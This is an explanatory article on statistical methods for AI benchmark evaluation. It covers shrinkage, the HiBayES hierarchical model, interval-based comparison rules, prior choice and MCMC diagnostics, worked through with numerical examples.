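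The best features differ between datasets, so evaluators need a way to compare features without knowing the true accuracies. One method is to hold back a fifth of the items, fit the model on the rest and compare its estimates with the held-back scores. In the chatbot data, sampling error in the held-back scores made the chosen method's error look four times as large as it was. Kawano and colleagues derived a correction that brought the reported error to within about 7% of the true error.

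### When the prediction is poor

When the regression predicts poorly, the gaps between its predictions and the scores are large. This raises the estimate of τ² and gives more weight to each topic's own data. If the regression typically missed by 30 points instead of 8, the agent tasks' own score would have a weight of 0.79. Even a wrong prediction of 75% would then raise the estimate only from 40% to 47%.

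Fogliato and colleagues saw this happen in image recognition. On handwritten digits, where accuracy differed widely between groups, the regression did far worse than the raw scores, and the combined estimates stayed close to the raw ones. On the text-generation tasks of BIG-bench, the regression had almost 20 times the squared error of the raw scores. The combined estimate had much less error than the regression, but still 60% more than the raw scores.

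In *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, Li and Ignatiadis (2025) compared good and poor predictors on groups of Amazon reviews. With an off-the-shelf language model, the average predictions alone had 70% more squared error than the raw group averages, yet pooling the raw averages toward them reduced the error by 34%. With a fine-tuned version of the model, pooling reduced it by 84%. In a simulation with a deliberately flawed predictor, the same pooling increased the error by 21%. Their full method, which first uses the predictions to correct each group's average, reduced the error in all three cases, but it made the estimates worse for 19% of the Amazon groups with the fine-tuned model and 29% with the off-the-shelf one.

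Pooling toward the regression prediction makes the estimates for some topics worse, because τ² is a single average over all topics. Suppose the regression is accurate to within 8 points for almost every topic but wrongly predicts 75% for the agent tasks, perhaps because it treats them like short coding problems. The weight on the agent tasks' own score stays at 0.21, so the estimate becomes 68%, which is 28 points above the observed share and worse than the estimate from pooling toward the common mean.

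Intervals can be wrong as well as estimates. Yavuz and Kaplan (2026), in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, simulated a US school mathematics assessment and found that a standard hierarchical regression gave narrow but severely miscalibrated intervals for student subgroups. The intervals came close to their stated coverage when each regression coefficient had its own between-group variance, so that groups shared information only about effects that were similar across groups.

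If a decision depends on one topic, the evaluator may prefer a method that keeps that topic's interval reliable. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) describes an earlier method by Yu and Hoff for normally distributed data, which uses the prediction but maintains exact coverage for each group. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) offers another option for tasks with a few human grades and many automatic ones. The method uses the other tasks only to learn how automatic grades relate to human grades, then corrects the result with the target task's own human grades. This correction removes bias, so errors in the learned relationship make the estimate less precise but don't shift it.

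### Finding a model's worst topic

Evaluators often look for the lowest score in a table, but that score is biased downward because a topic can come last through difficulty, chance, or both. In the earlier example of twenty subdomains with ten items each and a true accuracy of 70%, the lowest observed score averages about 42%. Each score is unbiased before selection, and the 28-point error comes from choosing the lowest after seeing the results. The highest score is biased upward for the same reason.

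Shrinkage counteracts this selection bias by moving extreme scores back toward their predictions. If the model's shared distribution is right, shrinkage removes all of the bias on average. The posterior already accounts for all the scores, so choosing a topic based on them adds no further error.

The most detailed recent test comes from medicine. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, simulated clinical trials with 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups. In one scenario, the treatment worked in every subgroup except one. They compared raw subgroup estimates with six versions of shrinkage toward the overall effect. The table gives bias on the log hazard ratio scale, where 0.29 means a hazard ratio about a third too high. A positive bias therefore makes the treatment look worse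 than it is, like an accuracy score that is too low.

| | No shrinkage | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the truly worst subgroup came last | 51% | 63% to 67% |
| Subgroup that came last: bias | 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.11 |
| Subgroup that came last: coverage of 95% intervals | 81% | 89% to 93% |
| Truly worst subgroup: bias | 0.00 | −0.24 to −0.09 |
| Truly worst subgroup: coverage of 95% intervals | 95% | 73% to 93% |

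Shrinkage identified the worst subgroup more often and estimated the apparent worst one more accurately. This is probably partly because the subgroups ranged from 15% to 80% of the patients, so the small ones ranked last by chance more often without shrinkage.

The last two rows show the drawback of shrinkage. If a researcher always looked at the same ineffective subgroup, the raw estimate would be unbiased, but every version of shrinkage would make the treatment look better there than it was. The versions that shrank the most overstated the benefit most. A second simulation, with 500 patients and 15 subgroups, gave similar results. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to language model accuracies, but the selection problem is the same.

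*Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares corrections for selection bias in randomised experiments, concludes that the right correction depends on the decision maker's goal. For language models, pooled scores are a sensible way to choose which topic to investigate. To measure how weak the model is on that topic, the evaluator can run new items and score them separately. Luck in the first round doesn't affect the new items, so their raw score has no selection bias. With 50 new items and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 6.5 points.

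## A multilevel logistic model of subdomains, domains and models

Scoring new items separately works for one weak topic, but most evaluations compare several models on many topics. HiBayES, which the UK AI Security Institute released in May 2025, can estimate all these accuracies together. It needs no features such as historical difficulty because it uses how the results are grouped. A low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for other reasoning benchmarks and, to a lesser extent, for coding.

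Luettgau and colleagues designed the multilevel model as an alternative to declaring the language model with the highest score the best, or averaging the scores and running a separate t-test for each comparison. Even t-tests are unusual. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

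### The equation, line by line

HiBayES is a family of generalised linear models, which extend linear regression to outcomes such as right-or-wrong answers. The version for several models has three levels. For model m, domain d and subdomain k, its core is

- C_mdk ~ Binomial(N_mdk, θ_mdk)
- logit(θ_mdk) = a_mdk
- a_mdk ~ Normal(b_md, τ_sub²)
- b_md ~ Normal(c_m, τ_dom²)

The first line represents sampling error. Luettgau and colleagues advise in a flowchart that deterministic outputs need no statistics, but this is true only for accuracy on the fixed set of items.

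The second line converts accuracy to a logit, the logarithm of the odds. An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, 75% has 1.10 and 88% has 1.99. Logits have no upper or lower limit, so the model can add effects without predicting an accuracy above 100%. The same change in the logit changes accuracy by fewer percentage points near 0% or 100%. Adding 1 to the logit raises an accuracy of 50% to 73%, but raises 90% only to 96%.

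In the third line, the subdomain's logit comes from a normal distribution centred on b, the model's general level in that domain. The spread τ_sub measures how much one model's results differ between, say, two coding benchmarks. In the fourth line, the model's levels in domains such as coding and reasoning vary in the same way around c, its overall level, with spread τ_dom. If τ_sub were zero, the model would have the same accuracy on all coding benchmarks, which is complete pooling within the domain. If τ_dom were zero, the division into domains would make no difference.

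The overall level and the two spreads also have priors. A sampler draws thousands of combinations of all the unknowns from the posterior. The inverse logit, θ = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), converts the logits in each draw to accuracies.

### How one subdomain's results reach another

Evidence from one subdomain affects the estimate for another only through their shared domain or, if they belong to different domains, through the model's overall level. Each step between them adds variance, so evidence from more distant subdomains counts for less.

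The four subdomains of the opening example show how much less. Suppose τ_sub is 0.6 and τ_dom is 0.4 on the logit scale, and the prior on the overall level is flat. The calculation also treats the logits of the observed shares as normally distributed, which is only a rough approximation for ten items. Calculating the estimate for the long agent tasks then takes four steps.

1. Each subdomain's score is evidence about its domain, with variance s² + τ_sub². For the 200 short functions this is 0.03 + 0.36 = 0.39. For the 3,000 reading items it is 0.003 + 0.36, or about 0.36, hardly any better.
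2. The two reasoning subdomains together put the reasoning level at 1.39, with variance 0.20. Going up to the overall level and down to coding adds τ_dom² twice, so as evidence about coding the variance is 0.52.
3. Combining this with the short functions, whose logit is 1.10, gives a coding level of 1.22 with variance 0.22. For a new coding subdomain the variance is 0.22 + 0.36 = 0.58. The prediction for the agent tasks is therefore about 77%.
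4. The agent tasks' own score has a logit of −0.41 and a variance of 0.42. The weight on it is 0.58/(0.58 + 0.42), or 58%, and the final estimate is 0.27, an accuracy of 57%.

| Evidence | Items | Weight in the agent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Long agent tasks | 10 | 58% |
| Short functions | 200 | 24% |
| Reading comprehension | 3,000 | 10% |
| Logic puzzles | 40 | 8% |

The 3,000 reading items have barely more influence than the 40 logic puzzles. Extra items make the reading score more precise, but they don't reduce the real differences between subdomains. If the model had got 85% of the short functions right instead of 75%, the agent estimate would rise from 57% to 60%. A similar logit gain in reading comprehension, from 88% to 93%, would raise it only to 58%.

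The result also depends on whether the domains group the tasks well. Here the hierarchy pulls the agent tasks more strongly toward short functions, because both are coding, and the estimate is higher than the 52.6% from pooling toward a common mean. If task length matters more than subject, the only correction available from the data is through higher estimates of the spreads, and two domains provide very little information about τ_dom.

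### Two applications

Luettgau and colleagues demonstrated the method on two models from 2024, so the scores are only illustrations. They first estimated the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in coding and reasoning, using 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items with one attempt at each. This application left out the subdomain level. The estimated accuracy was 47% in coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% in reasoning (83% to 85%).

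The second application adds GPT-4o and the subdomains. The coding items come from MBPP (257 short Python problems) and DS-1000 (1,000 data science problems). The reasoning items come from BoolQ (3,270 yes-or-no questions) and RACE-H (3,498 reading comprehension questions from school exams). The two models' intervals were 34% to 40% and 47% to 53% on DS-1000, and 75% to 78% and 80% to 83% on BoolQ. A third application, to the agent benchmark GAIA, adds task difficulty and reasoning effort.

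For the first application, Luettgau and colleagues also ran a conventional paired t-test, because the same model took both sets of items, and got a very large t-value of 27.3. They object that the test requires equally long lists of coding and reasoning results, so an evaluator has to pad the shorter list or discard part of the longer one. But a paired test is the wrong choice here, because a coding item has no natural partner among the reasoning items. An unpaired comparison works with lists of any length. Dividing the difference of 37 points by √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is 1.5 points, gives a ratio of about 25, and the 95% interval for the difference is 34 to 40 points.

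### Did pooling change the estimates?

Luettgau and colleagues plot conventional standard errors beside their own 95% intervals and conclude that the standard errors are much too narrow and may lead to overconfidence. But a bar of one standard error either side is about half as long as a 95% interval even when the two methods agree. The table therefore shows the standard errors multiplied by 1.96, which makes the comparison fair. It uses the published mean as the observed share or, for DS-1000 and BoolQ, the midpoint of the published interval.

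| Estimate | Items | Published 95% interval | Ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coding | 1,257 | 44% to 49% | 44% to 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning | 6,768 | 83% to 85% | 83% to 85% |
| DS-1000, lower-scoring model | 1,000 | 34% to 40% | 34% to 40% |
| DS-1000, higher-scoring model | 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 47% to 53% |
| BoolQ, lower-scoring model | 3,270 | 75% to 78% | 75% to 78% |
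| BoolQ, higher-scoring model | 3,270 | 80% to 83% | 80% to 83% |

The intervals are almost identical, as expected with so many items. Claude's coding score has a standard error of 0.056 on the logit scale. Even if τ were only 0.3, much less than the gap between the two domains suggests, the score would keep 97% of its distance from the mean and move by less than one point. Luettgau and colleagues write in the institute's announcement of the method that the comparison of the two models gave differences similar to those from t-tests.

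Pooling matters for small groups, and the HiBayES paper recommends its framework especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. These two applications can't support that recommendation, since the smallest subdomain has 257 items. With τ_sub at 0.6, a subdomain with 257 items and 70% accuracy keeps 95% of its distance from the domain level, and with ten items it would keep 43%. A more informative test would draw ten items at random from each benchmark, fit the model, and compare the estimates with the scores on all the items. Fogliato and colleagues tested their regression method in roughly this way.

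### Which average is the overall score?

The overall score was the one result that the method changed considerably. Claude answered about 78% of all the items correctly, and most of the items were reasoning items. The HiBayES estimate is midway between the two domains on the logit scale, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 68%.

This ten-point drop comes from giving the two domains equal weight, which needs no Bayesian model, and not from partial pooling. The plain mean of the two accuracies is 65.5%, and averaging logits instead of percentages raises it to 68%. A regulator with a 75% threshold would pass the model on the average before the drop but fail it on either of these two, so the choice of weights should be explicit.

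The same weighting problem remains within each domain. The first application ignores subdomains, and DS-1000 contributes 1,000 of the 1,257 coding items, so it largely determines the coding score. For example, a model that scores 37% on DS-1000 and 86% on MBPP would score 47% on coding if every item counted equally, but 61.5% if the two benchmarks counted equally.

Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that one could average the domains first, but argue that this would not give a reliable standard error. However, the formula for weighted averages from the opening section gives a standard error of 0.7 points and an interval from 64% to 67%. Their own interval for the overall score is far wider and covers both domains' intervals, from coding in the forties to reasoning in the eighties.

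The two intervals differ so much in width because they describe different quantities. The narrow one is for the average accuracy on coding and reasoning, which the evaluators measured precisely, while the wide one is for the centre of the assumed distribution of all domains, including domains that nobody tested. Two domains 37 points apart are too few to estimate that centre precisely, however many items each contains. An evaluator who wants the average of the tested domains can still get it from HiBayES by averaging the two accuracies within each posterior draw.

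### When one interval overlaps another

To decide whether two models differ, Luettgau and colleagues compare the models' 95% intervals. If the intervals don't overlap, they conclude that the models perform differently. If the intervals overlap partly, the result is inconclusive. If the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, they conclude that the models perform equally well. They consider being able to conclude this a great advantage over significance tests, which cannot show that two models are equal even when they find no difference.

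HiBayES and *Don't Pass@k* (2025), another Bayesian framework for evaluating language models, both declare a difference only when the 95% intervals don't overlap. This rule is stricter than checking whether a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. For two equally precise estimates, the separate intervals stop overlapping when the difference exceeds 3.9 standard errors of a single score, but the interval for the difference already excludes zero at 2.8. Suppose one model gets 500 of 1,000 items right and another gets 550. Their intervals, 47% to 53% and 52% to 58%, overlap slightly, so the result is inconclusive under the rule. Yet if the two estimates are independent, the second model is better with a probability of about 99%.

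Concluding that two models are equal is a more serious problem, because a wide interval can contain almost any accuracy. The table compares three results with a model that gets 500 of 1,000 items right and has an interval from 47% to 53%. All the intervals use a uniform prior and no pooling.

| Other model's result | 95% interval | Verdict | Probability that accuracies are within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
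| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | Equal | 22% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% | Inconclusive | 17% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 57% to 63% | Different | 1% |

The observed share is 60% in every row. With ten items, the rule classifies the models as equal, although the probability that their accuracies are within five points of each other is only 22%. It does so because too little is known about the second model. An evaluator who wanted to show that a new model was no more dangerous than an old one could get the same result by running fewer tests.

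The rule also misses cases where two models are practically equal. Models tested on the same number of items have intervals of nearly the same width, so neither interval fits inside the other unless the scores are almost identical. If two models each answered 100,000 items and scored 50.0% and 50.1%, their intervals would overlap only partly and, under the rule, the result would be inconclusive. But the difference would be known to within half a point, which is close enough to equality for almost any purpose.

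### The posterior of the difference

It is better to estimate the difference between two models' accuracies directly than to compare their separate intervals. Every posterior draw contains an accuracy for each model, so subtracting one from the other in each draw gives the posterior distribution of the difference, δ. This also accounts for any correlation between the two estimates. An evaluator can report the mean of δ, its 95% interval and the share of draws in which the first model is more accurate.

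To claim that two models are equally accurate, an evaluator must choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. If the whole 95% interval for δ lies within the margin on either side of zero, the models count as equivalent. If the whole interval lies outside that range, they differ by more than the margin. Otherwise the evaluator needs more data. In the example of 6 out of 10 against 500 out of 1,000, the interval for δ runs from about −19 to +33 points, which is too wide to show equivalence under any sensible margin.

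On DS-1000, the two models' published scores differ by about 13 points, with an interval from 9 to 17 if their estimates are independent. On BoolQ they differ by about 5 points, with an interval from 3 to 7. A user who cares about any difference over 2 points should treat the models as different on both benchmarks. A user who can ignore differences of up to 8 points should treat them as equivalent on BoolQ but different on DS-1000. Evaluators have to base this margin on how the models will be used rather than on the data, and they should state it before they see the results.

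Showing equivalence takes many items. If two models each have an observed accuracy of 50%, the interval for their difference fits within ±5 points only when each has answered about 770 independent items. A margin of ±2 points requires about 4,800.

HiBayES uses the highest posterior density interval, which is the narrowest range holding 95% of the probability. *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it* (Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues, 2024) points out that this interval depends on the scale the analyst uses. (HDI is another abbreviation for the interval, and ROPE, the region of practical equivalence, is the range within the margin.) For example, after ten right answers out of ten and a uniform prior, the narrowest interval on the percentage scale is 76% to 100%. The narrowest interval on the logit scale, converted back to percentages, is 66% to 99.6%. An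 analyst asking whether the accuracy exceeds 70% would therefore conclude that it does when using the percentage scale, but remain undecided when using the logit scale.

This matters for HiBayES because it estimates effects in logits, while most readers want percentages. A central interval, with 2.5% of the probability on each side, runs from 72% to 99.8% whichever scale the analyst uses. But the scale matters for a difference between two accuracies, because the same difference in logits can correspond to different numbers of percentage points. The simplest solution is to choose a margin in percentage points, calculate δ on that scale, and report the probability that δ lies within the margin.

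Arawjo makes a similar recommendation without a Bayesian model of the groups. His software, evalstats, reports intervals for differences between pairs of models, because overlapping error bars do not show which model is best. When two models answer the same items, subtracting their results item by item also cancels some of the noise they share. The HiBayES equation uses only the number of right answers in each subdomain, so it cannot cancel this noise.

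### Many comparisons in one model

Two models and four subdomains allow many comparisons, and each one can show a difference by chance. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, calculate that eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes false alarms less likely but can also hide real effects. In their example, a programme for premature babies at eight sites, the correction reduced the number of sites with a significant effect from seven to five.

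Luettgau and colleagues argue that a single joint model makes such corrections unnecessary. They rely on the mechanism that Gelman and colleagues describe. Classical corrections leave each estimate where it is and widen its interval, whereas partial pooling moves the estimates toward each other. Suppose two groups have the same sampling variance s², and τ is known. Pooling multiplies the difference between them by w = τ²/(τ² + s²) and the uncertainty of that difference by √w. The z-score, which is the difference divided by its uncertainty, therefore shrinks by a factor of

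w/√w = √w = 1/√(1 + s²/τ²)

If τ equals s, the factor is 0.71, and a raw z-score must reach 2.8 for the adjusted score to reach the usual threshold of 1.96. If τ is much smaller than s, almost no difference remains significant. If τ is much larger, the z-scores barely change. The size of the correction depends on how much the groups appear to differ, while the Bonferroni correction depends only on the number of tests.

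This is useful in the earlier example of twenty equally difficult subdomains with ten items each. If one subdomain scores 4 out of 10 and another 9 out of 10, the difference has a z-score of 2.75 and looks significant on its own. But there are 190 pairs, and the twenty scores together vary about as much as sampling error would produce. The estimate of τ is therefore small, and the estimated difference between the two subdomains mostly disappears.

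Gelman and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation based on a study of coaching for the SAT, a US college admissions test, in eight schools. The standard errors for the schools' effects were between 9 and 18 points. They drew true effects with a standard deviation of either 5 or 10 points and compared all 28 pairs of schools in each of 1,000 runs.

| Spread of true effects | Method | Significant comparisons | Of these, correct direction |
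|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Separate estimates | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Hierarchical model | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Separate estimates | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Hierarchical model | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller spread, the separate estimates produced at least one significant comparison in 47% of runs, compared with only 5% for the hierarchical model. More than a third of the significant results from the separate estimates had the wrong sign. With the larger spread, however, the hierarchical model correctly identified the better school in about 3% of all comparisons, compared with about 10% for the separate estimates. The simulation drew the school effects from a normal distribution, as the hierarchical model assumes, so the model would probably do less well if a few schools were very unusual.

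When groups differ widely, pooling can be less conservative than a classical correction. Gelman and colleagues compared average mathematics scores across US states and identified more differences with confidence using a hierarchical model than using a correction for false discoveries. Part of the increase may come from their cutoff. They accepted a difference when 95% of the posterior draws had the same sign, which is easier to satisfy than a two-sided test at the 5% level.

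One joint model has other advantages over many t-tests. A t-test compares two sets of results, so someone with five models and ten benchmarks needs many tests and must decide beforehand what to average. A joint model keeps the results separate, and an evaluator can use the same posterior draws to answer questions about a subdomain, a domain or a whole model. The evaluator can also add effects for prompts or reasoning effort. HiBayES makes much of this routine, although its *Getting Started* page warns that the package is still in development and users should expect bugs.

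The protection against false alarms comes from the shared distribution, and it is only as good as that distribution. Estimating everything in one model is not enough, because an ordinary regression with a separate coefficient for every subdomain does that too, and its chance of a false alarm is the same as with separate tests. Gelman and colleagues caution against treating 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 categories as 120 exchangeable groups. They also accept that classical corrections can make sense where many effects are truly zero, as in some genetic studies. Arawjo is more cautious about small samples, and his software reports no statistics below 15 items. A pooled estimate from ten items may still be useful, but much of its precision comes from assumptions about the other subdomains.

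HiBayES may also pool too little for comparisons between models. It has no domain effect that models share, and it pulls each subdomain estimate toward the same model's level in that domain. Suppose some subdomains are harder for all models, so that accuracies vary by 20 points between subdomains, while the gap between two models varies by only 3 points. With ten items per subdomain and a standard error of 15 points for each score, HiBayES gives each model's own subdomain score a weight of 64%, so 64% of any chance gap between the models remains after pooling. If the evaluator pooled the gaps themselves, only about 2% would remain.

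## Choosing the prior, fitting the model and checking it

The amount of pooling in HiBayES depends on the spreads between domains and between subdomains. The examples so far have mostly assumed values for these spreads, but a real analysis has to estimate them, and with only two or three domains the prior largely determines the result.

### How little two domains reveal about τ

Suppose the evaluators knew every domain's accuracy exactly. They would still have only a few draws from the distribution whose spread they want to know. If the logits follow a normal distribution, the usual 95% confidence interval for τ is the observed standard deviation between domains, multiplied by these factors:

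| Number of domains | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

In the first HiBayES application, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning, or −0.12 and 1.66 in logits. These logits are 1.78 apart, so their standard deviation is 1.78/√2 = 1.26, and the interval for τ runs from 0.56 to 40 logits. If τ were 40 logits, nearly every domain would have an accuracy of almost exactly 0% or 100%. Narrowing this interval would require more domains, not more items per domain.

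A Bayesian analysis has the same difficulty. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) examines a flat prior, under which all values of τ are equally likely. With one or two groups, the posterior is not a valid probability distribution, because its total is infinite. In effect, the estimate of τ is infinite and there is no pooling. With three groups, the posterior is valid but very wide. In the SAT coaching study, the flat prior worked well with all eight schools, but with only the first three, the posterior had a long tail of unreasonably high values of τ.

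Gelman therefore recommends the flat prior only when there are about five or more groups. With fewer groups, he recommends a weakly informative prior, which is deliberately vaguer than what the analyst actually knows but still makes absurd values unlikely.

### The usual priors

Most analysts put the prior on τ itself, because a standard deviation is easier to picture than a variance or its inverse. The common choices all peak at zero and decline. *justify my love* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, lists them from the lightest tail to the heaviest: half-normal (the right half of a bell curve), exponential, half-t and half-Cauchy. It suggests choosing a value that τ is unlikely to exceed, then setting the prior's scale so that the probability of exceeding it is 10%.

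Suppose each prior is scaled so that τ, the standard deviation between domains on the logit scale, has a 10% probability of exceeding 1. The probability that τ exceeds 3 is then less than one in a million under the half-normal, 0.1% under the exponential, 0.6% under a half-t with three degrees of freedom and 3.4% under the half-Cauchy. With τ at 3 and a mean accuracy of 50%, about a third of domains would have accuracies below 5% or above 95%.

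Statisticians disagree about the half-Cauchy, the prior with the heaviest tail. *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) recommends it as a default because it gives estimates with low error, including when most effects are close to zero. Gelman also suggested it in 2006 as a starting point when there are few groups. By 2018, according to the post *justify my love*, Gelman and several colleagues had turned against it because data simulated from it are often wildly implausible. Gelman then favoured a half-normal with scale 1, while the post's writer preferred an exponential and doubted that the choice between the lighter-tailed shapes mattered much.

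The scale can matter a lot. The same post fits a model with 200 observations and a separate effect for each. A conventional fit estimated τ at 0.57. One software package's default prior, which was meant to be vague, gave a posterior median of 0.01, so the differences between groups almost disappeared. An exponential prior with a 10% chance of exceeding 1 gave 0.42.

For right-or-wrong outcomes and five groups, *You don't need a retina specialist to know which way the wind* (2020) suggests a half-normal prior for τ with scale 0.5, or 0.1 or 0.2 in fields where nobody expects large effects. Even a scale of 1 can be too small. In *Prior recommendation for scale parameters in hierarchical models too strong?*, a thread on the Stan forum, a user reports logistic models in which τ often exceeded 10.

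An analyst can also use subject knowledge to fix τ at a single value. *Pinning the group-level variance parameters to speed computation for hierarchical models* (2026) often recommends this for large models. The exact value often has little effect on the results, as long as it is not so small that the group effects disappear or so large that the estimates become very noisy.

### The HiBayES prior with thousands of items and with twenty

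The first HiBayES application uses the prior τ ~ HalfNormal(0.1) on the logit scale. This prior puts 95% probability on values below 0.2. Near 50% accuracy, 0.2 corresponds to about five percentage points, but the two domains turned out to be 37 points apart.

The calculation is short if the prior on the model's overall level is flat and the logits of the observed shares are roughly normal. Let D be the gap of 1.78 logits, and s₁² and s₂² the sampling variances of the two scores. Each domain's true logit varies around the overall level with variance τ², so over repeated evaluations the gap has a mean of zero and a variance of

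V = 2τ² + s₁² + s₂²

The posterior density of τ is proportional to the prior times the density of the observed gap:

exp(−τ²/(2 × 0.1²)) × exp(−D²/(2V))/√V

For a given τ, partial pooling moves each domain's logit toward the other by D·s²/V, where s² is that domain's own sampling variance.

With the original 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, the sampling variances are 0.003 and 0.001. Sampling error this small can't explain the gap, so τ has to be large, and its posterior peaks at 0.34. Under the prior, values this high had a probability of about 1 in 1,750. This conflict between the prior and the data hardly affects the accuracy estimates, because s²/V is tiny.

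With 20 items per domain and the same shares, the sampling variances are 0.20 and 0.37. The gap is now 2.35 standard errors, which an ordinary test would still call significant. The data favour a τ of 1.1 over a τ of zero by about four to one, but the prior favours zero by more than 10²⁶ to one. The posterior for τ is therefore nearly the same as the prior, with a mean of 0.09 instead of 0.08, and the estimates are 62% for coding and 63% for reasoning. (HiBayES also has a prior on the overall level, centred on 50%, which would lower both by about a point.)

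The table repeats the calculation with wider priors.

| Prior on τ | Most probable τ, all items | Coding, 20 items | Reasoning, 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.34 | 62% | 63% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.72 | 56% | 73% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.92 | 52% | 78% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 0.91 | 52% | 79% |
| No pooling | – | 47% | 84% |

Changing the scale of the half-normal prior from 0.1 to 1 widens the estimated gap from under 2 points to about 25, while changing its shape to a half-Cauchy makes almost no difference. The second column shows that with thousands of items, the estimate of τ still depends on the prior, but the prior has a negligible effect on the two estimated accuracies.

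Luettgau and colleagues recommend their framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where their prior has the most influence. With 20 items per domain, the model pools the domains almost completely, and an evaluator would not learn that Claude was much weaker at coding. The 95% interval for reasoning would run from about 45% to 78%, which excludes the 84% found with the full data. Even with 100 items per domain, the estimates would be 55% for coding and 75% for reasoning. A half-normal prior with scale 1 gives a wider interval for reasoning at 20 items, roughly 51% to 92%, which includes 84%.

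The claim about small samples holds only if the prior's scale reflects how much such groups differ. A scale of 0.1 might suit similar topics within one benchmark, but coding and reading comprehension are much less alike. Luettgau and colleagues use the same scale for all three spreads in their comparison of two models, and scales between 0.1 and 1 in their analysis of the agent benchmark GAIA.

An evaluator can set the prior's scale from the results of earlier models. If their logits for coding and reasoning typically differed by about 1.4, a τ near 1 is plausible, since the typical gap between two domains is √2·τ. The evaluator can then refit the model with half and double the scale. If the conclusion changes, the sample is too small to settle the question, and the report should give the results under each prior. The imprecise-probability method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues makes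 this comparison systematically with a range of priors.

### Drawing from the posterior

With two domains, a computer can evaluate the posterior on a grid of τ values, which is enough for the table above. A model with several levels and dozens of subdomains has far too many combinations of parameter values for a grid. Software such as Stan or NumPyro, which HiBayES uses, instead draws a sample of these combinations with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The simplest version of this method has four steps.

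1. Start with arbitrary values for all the unknowns.
2. Propose a small random change and calculate the posterior density, up to a constant, as the prior times the probability of the data.
3. Accept the change if the density rises. If it falls, accept with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old one, and otherwise keep the current values and count them again.
4. Repeat thousands of times and discard the early part, called the warm-up.

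In the long run, the share of this chain's values that fall in any region approaches that region's posterior probability. If τ is below 0.2 in 30% of the draws, the posterior probability that τ is below 0.2 is about 30%. HiBayES uses the No-U-Turn Sampler, a more efficient algorithm that uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves. By default, HiBayES runs four chains, each with 2,000 warm-up draws and 2,000 to 4,000 further draws.

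Hierarchical models are difficult for these algorithms when τ may be small. If τ is 1, most subdomain logits lie within 2 of the domain's level, but if τ is 0.01, most lie within about 0.02. A plot of one subdomain's logit against τ looks like a funnel, with a wide mouth at large τ and a very narrow neck near zero. Steps that suit the mouth are far too large for the neck, which needs steps so small that they would take very long to cross the mouth. The problem is worst for small subdomains, because their data do little to narrow the range of plausible logits.

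The usual remedy is to rewrite the model. The centred form draws the subdomain's logit a directly from Normal(b, τ²), where b is the domain's level. The non-centred form is

a = b + τ·z, with z ~ Normal(0, 1)

Both forms describe the same distribution. In the non-centred form, the sampler works with z, whose prior has the same width whatever the value of τ, so with weak data the funnel mostly disappears. With thousands of items in a subdomain, the data determine the value of a almost exactly. Any change in τ then requires a matching change in z, and the non-centred form can be slower. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018) suggests avoiding the choice by using a prior that rules out values of τ near zero, but only as an idea to explore.

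The equation for Luettgau and colleagues' first application uses the non-centred form only for the overall level and draws the two domain logits directly, although they describe the application as non-centred. Drawing the logits directly is probably the better choice with so many items per domain. Their model with subdomains uses the non-centred form throughout.

### Did the sampler work?

Three diagnostics show whether the draws are likely to represent the posterior.

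A divergence is a warning that the sampler's simulated path has moved far from the correct one, usually because the posterior curves too sharply for the step size. In a hierarchical model, divergences often occur near the neck of the funnel, where τ is small. If the sampler misses that region, the estimate of τ will be too high and the model will pool too little. Luettgau and colleagues recommend that a fit ideally have no divergences. Smaller steps or the non-centred form often remove them.

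R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. Chains that started in different places should end up covering the same values, which makes R-hat close to 1.00. If one chain stays near τ = 0.05 and another near τ = 0.5, R-hat is well above 1 and the draws are unusable.

The number of effective draws accounts for the correlation between successive draws. If each draw has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, 8,000 draws estimate the mean about as precisely as 420 independent ones. Luettgau and colleagues ask for at least as many effective draws as there are draws in one chain. This number reflects only how precise the computation is, and running the sampler longer adds no information about the language model.

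All three diagnostics can look perfect when the prior is badly chosen, because they only test whether the software computed the posterior correctly. Under HalfNormal(0.1), the correct posterior for 20 items per domain still puts both accuracies just above 60%.

### Simulating data from the model

A prior predictive check can reveal such a prior before anyone runs the evaluation. The analyst draws τ from its prior, draws domain accuracies given τ, simulates answers, and checks whether the results look realistic. According to *justify my love*, the simulated data should cover a slightly wider range than the data sets an expert would find plausible.

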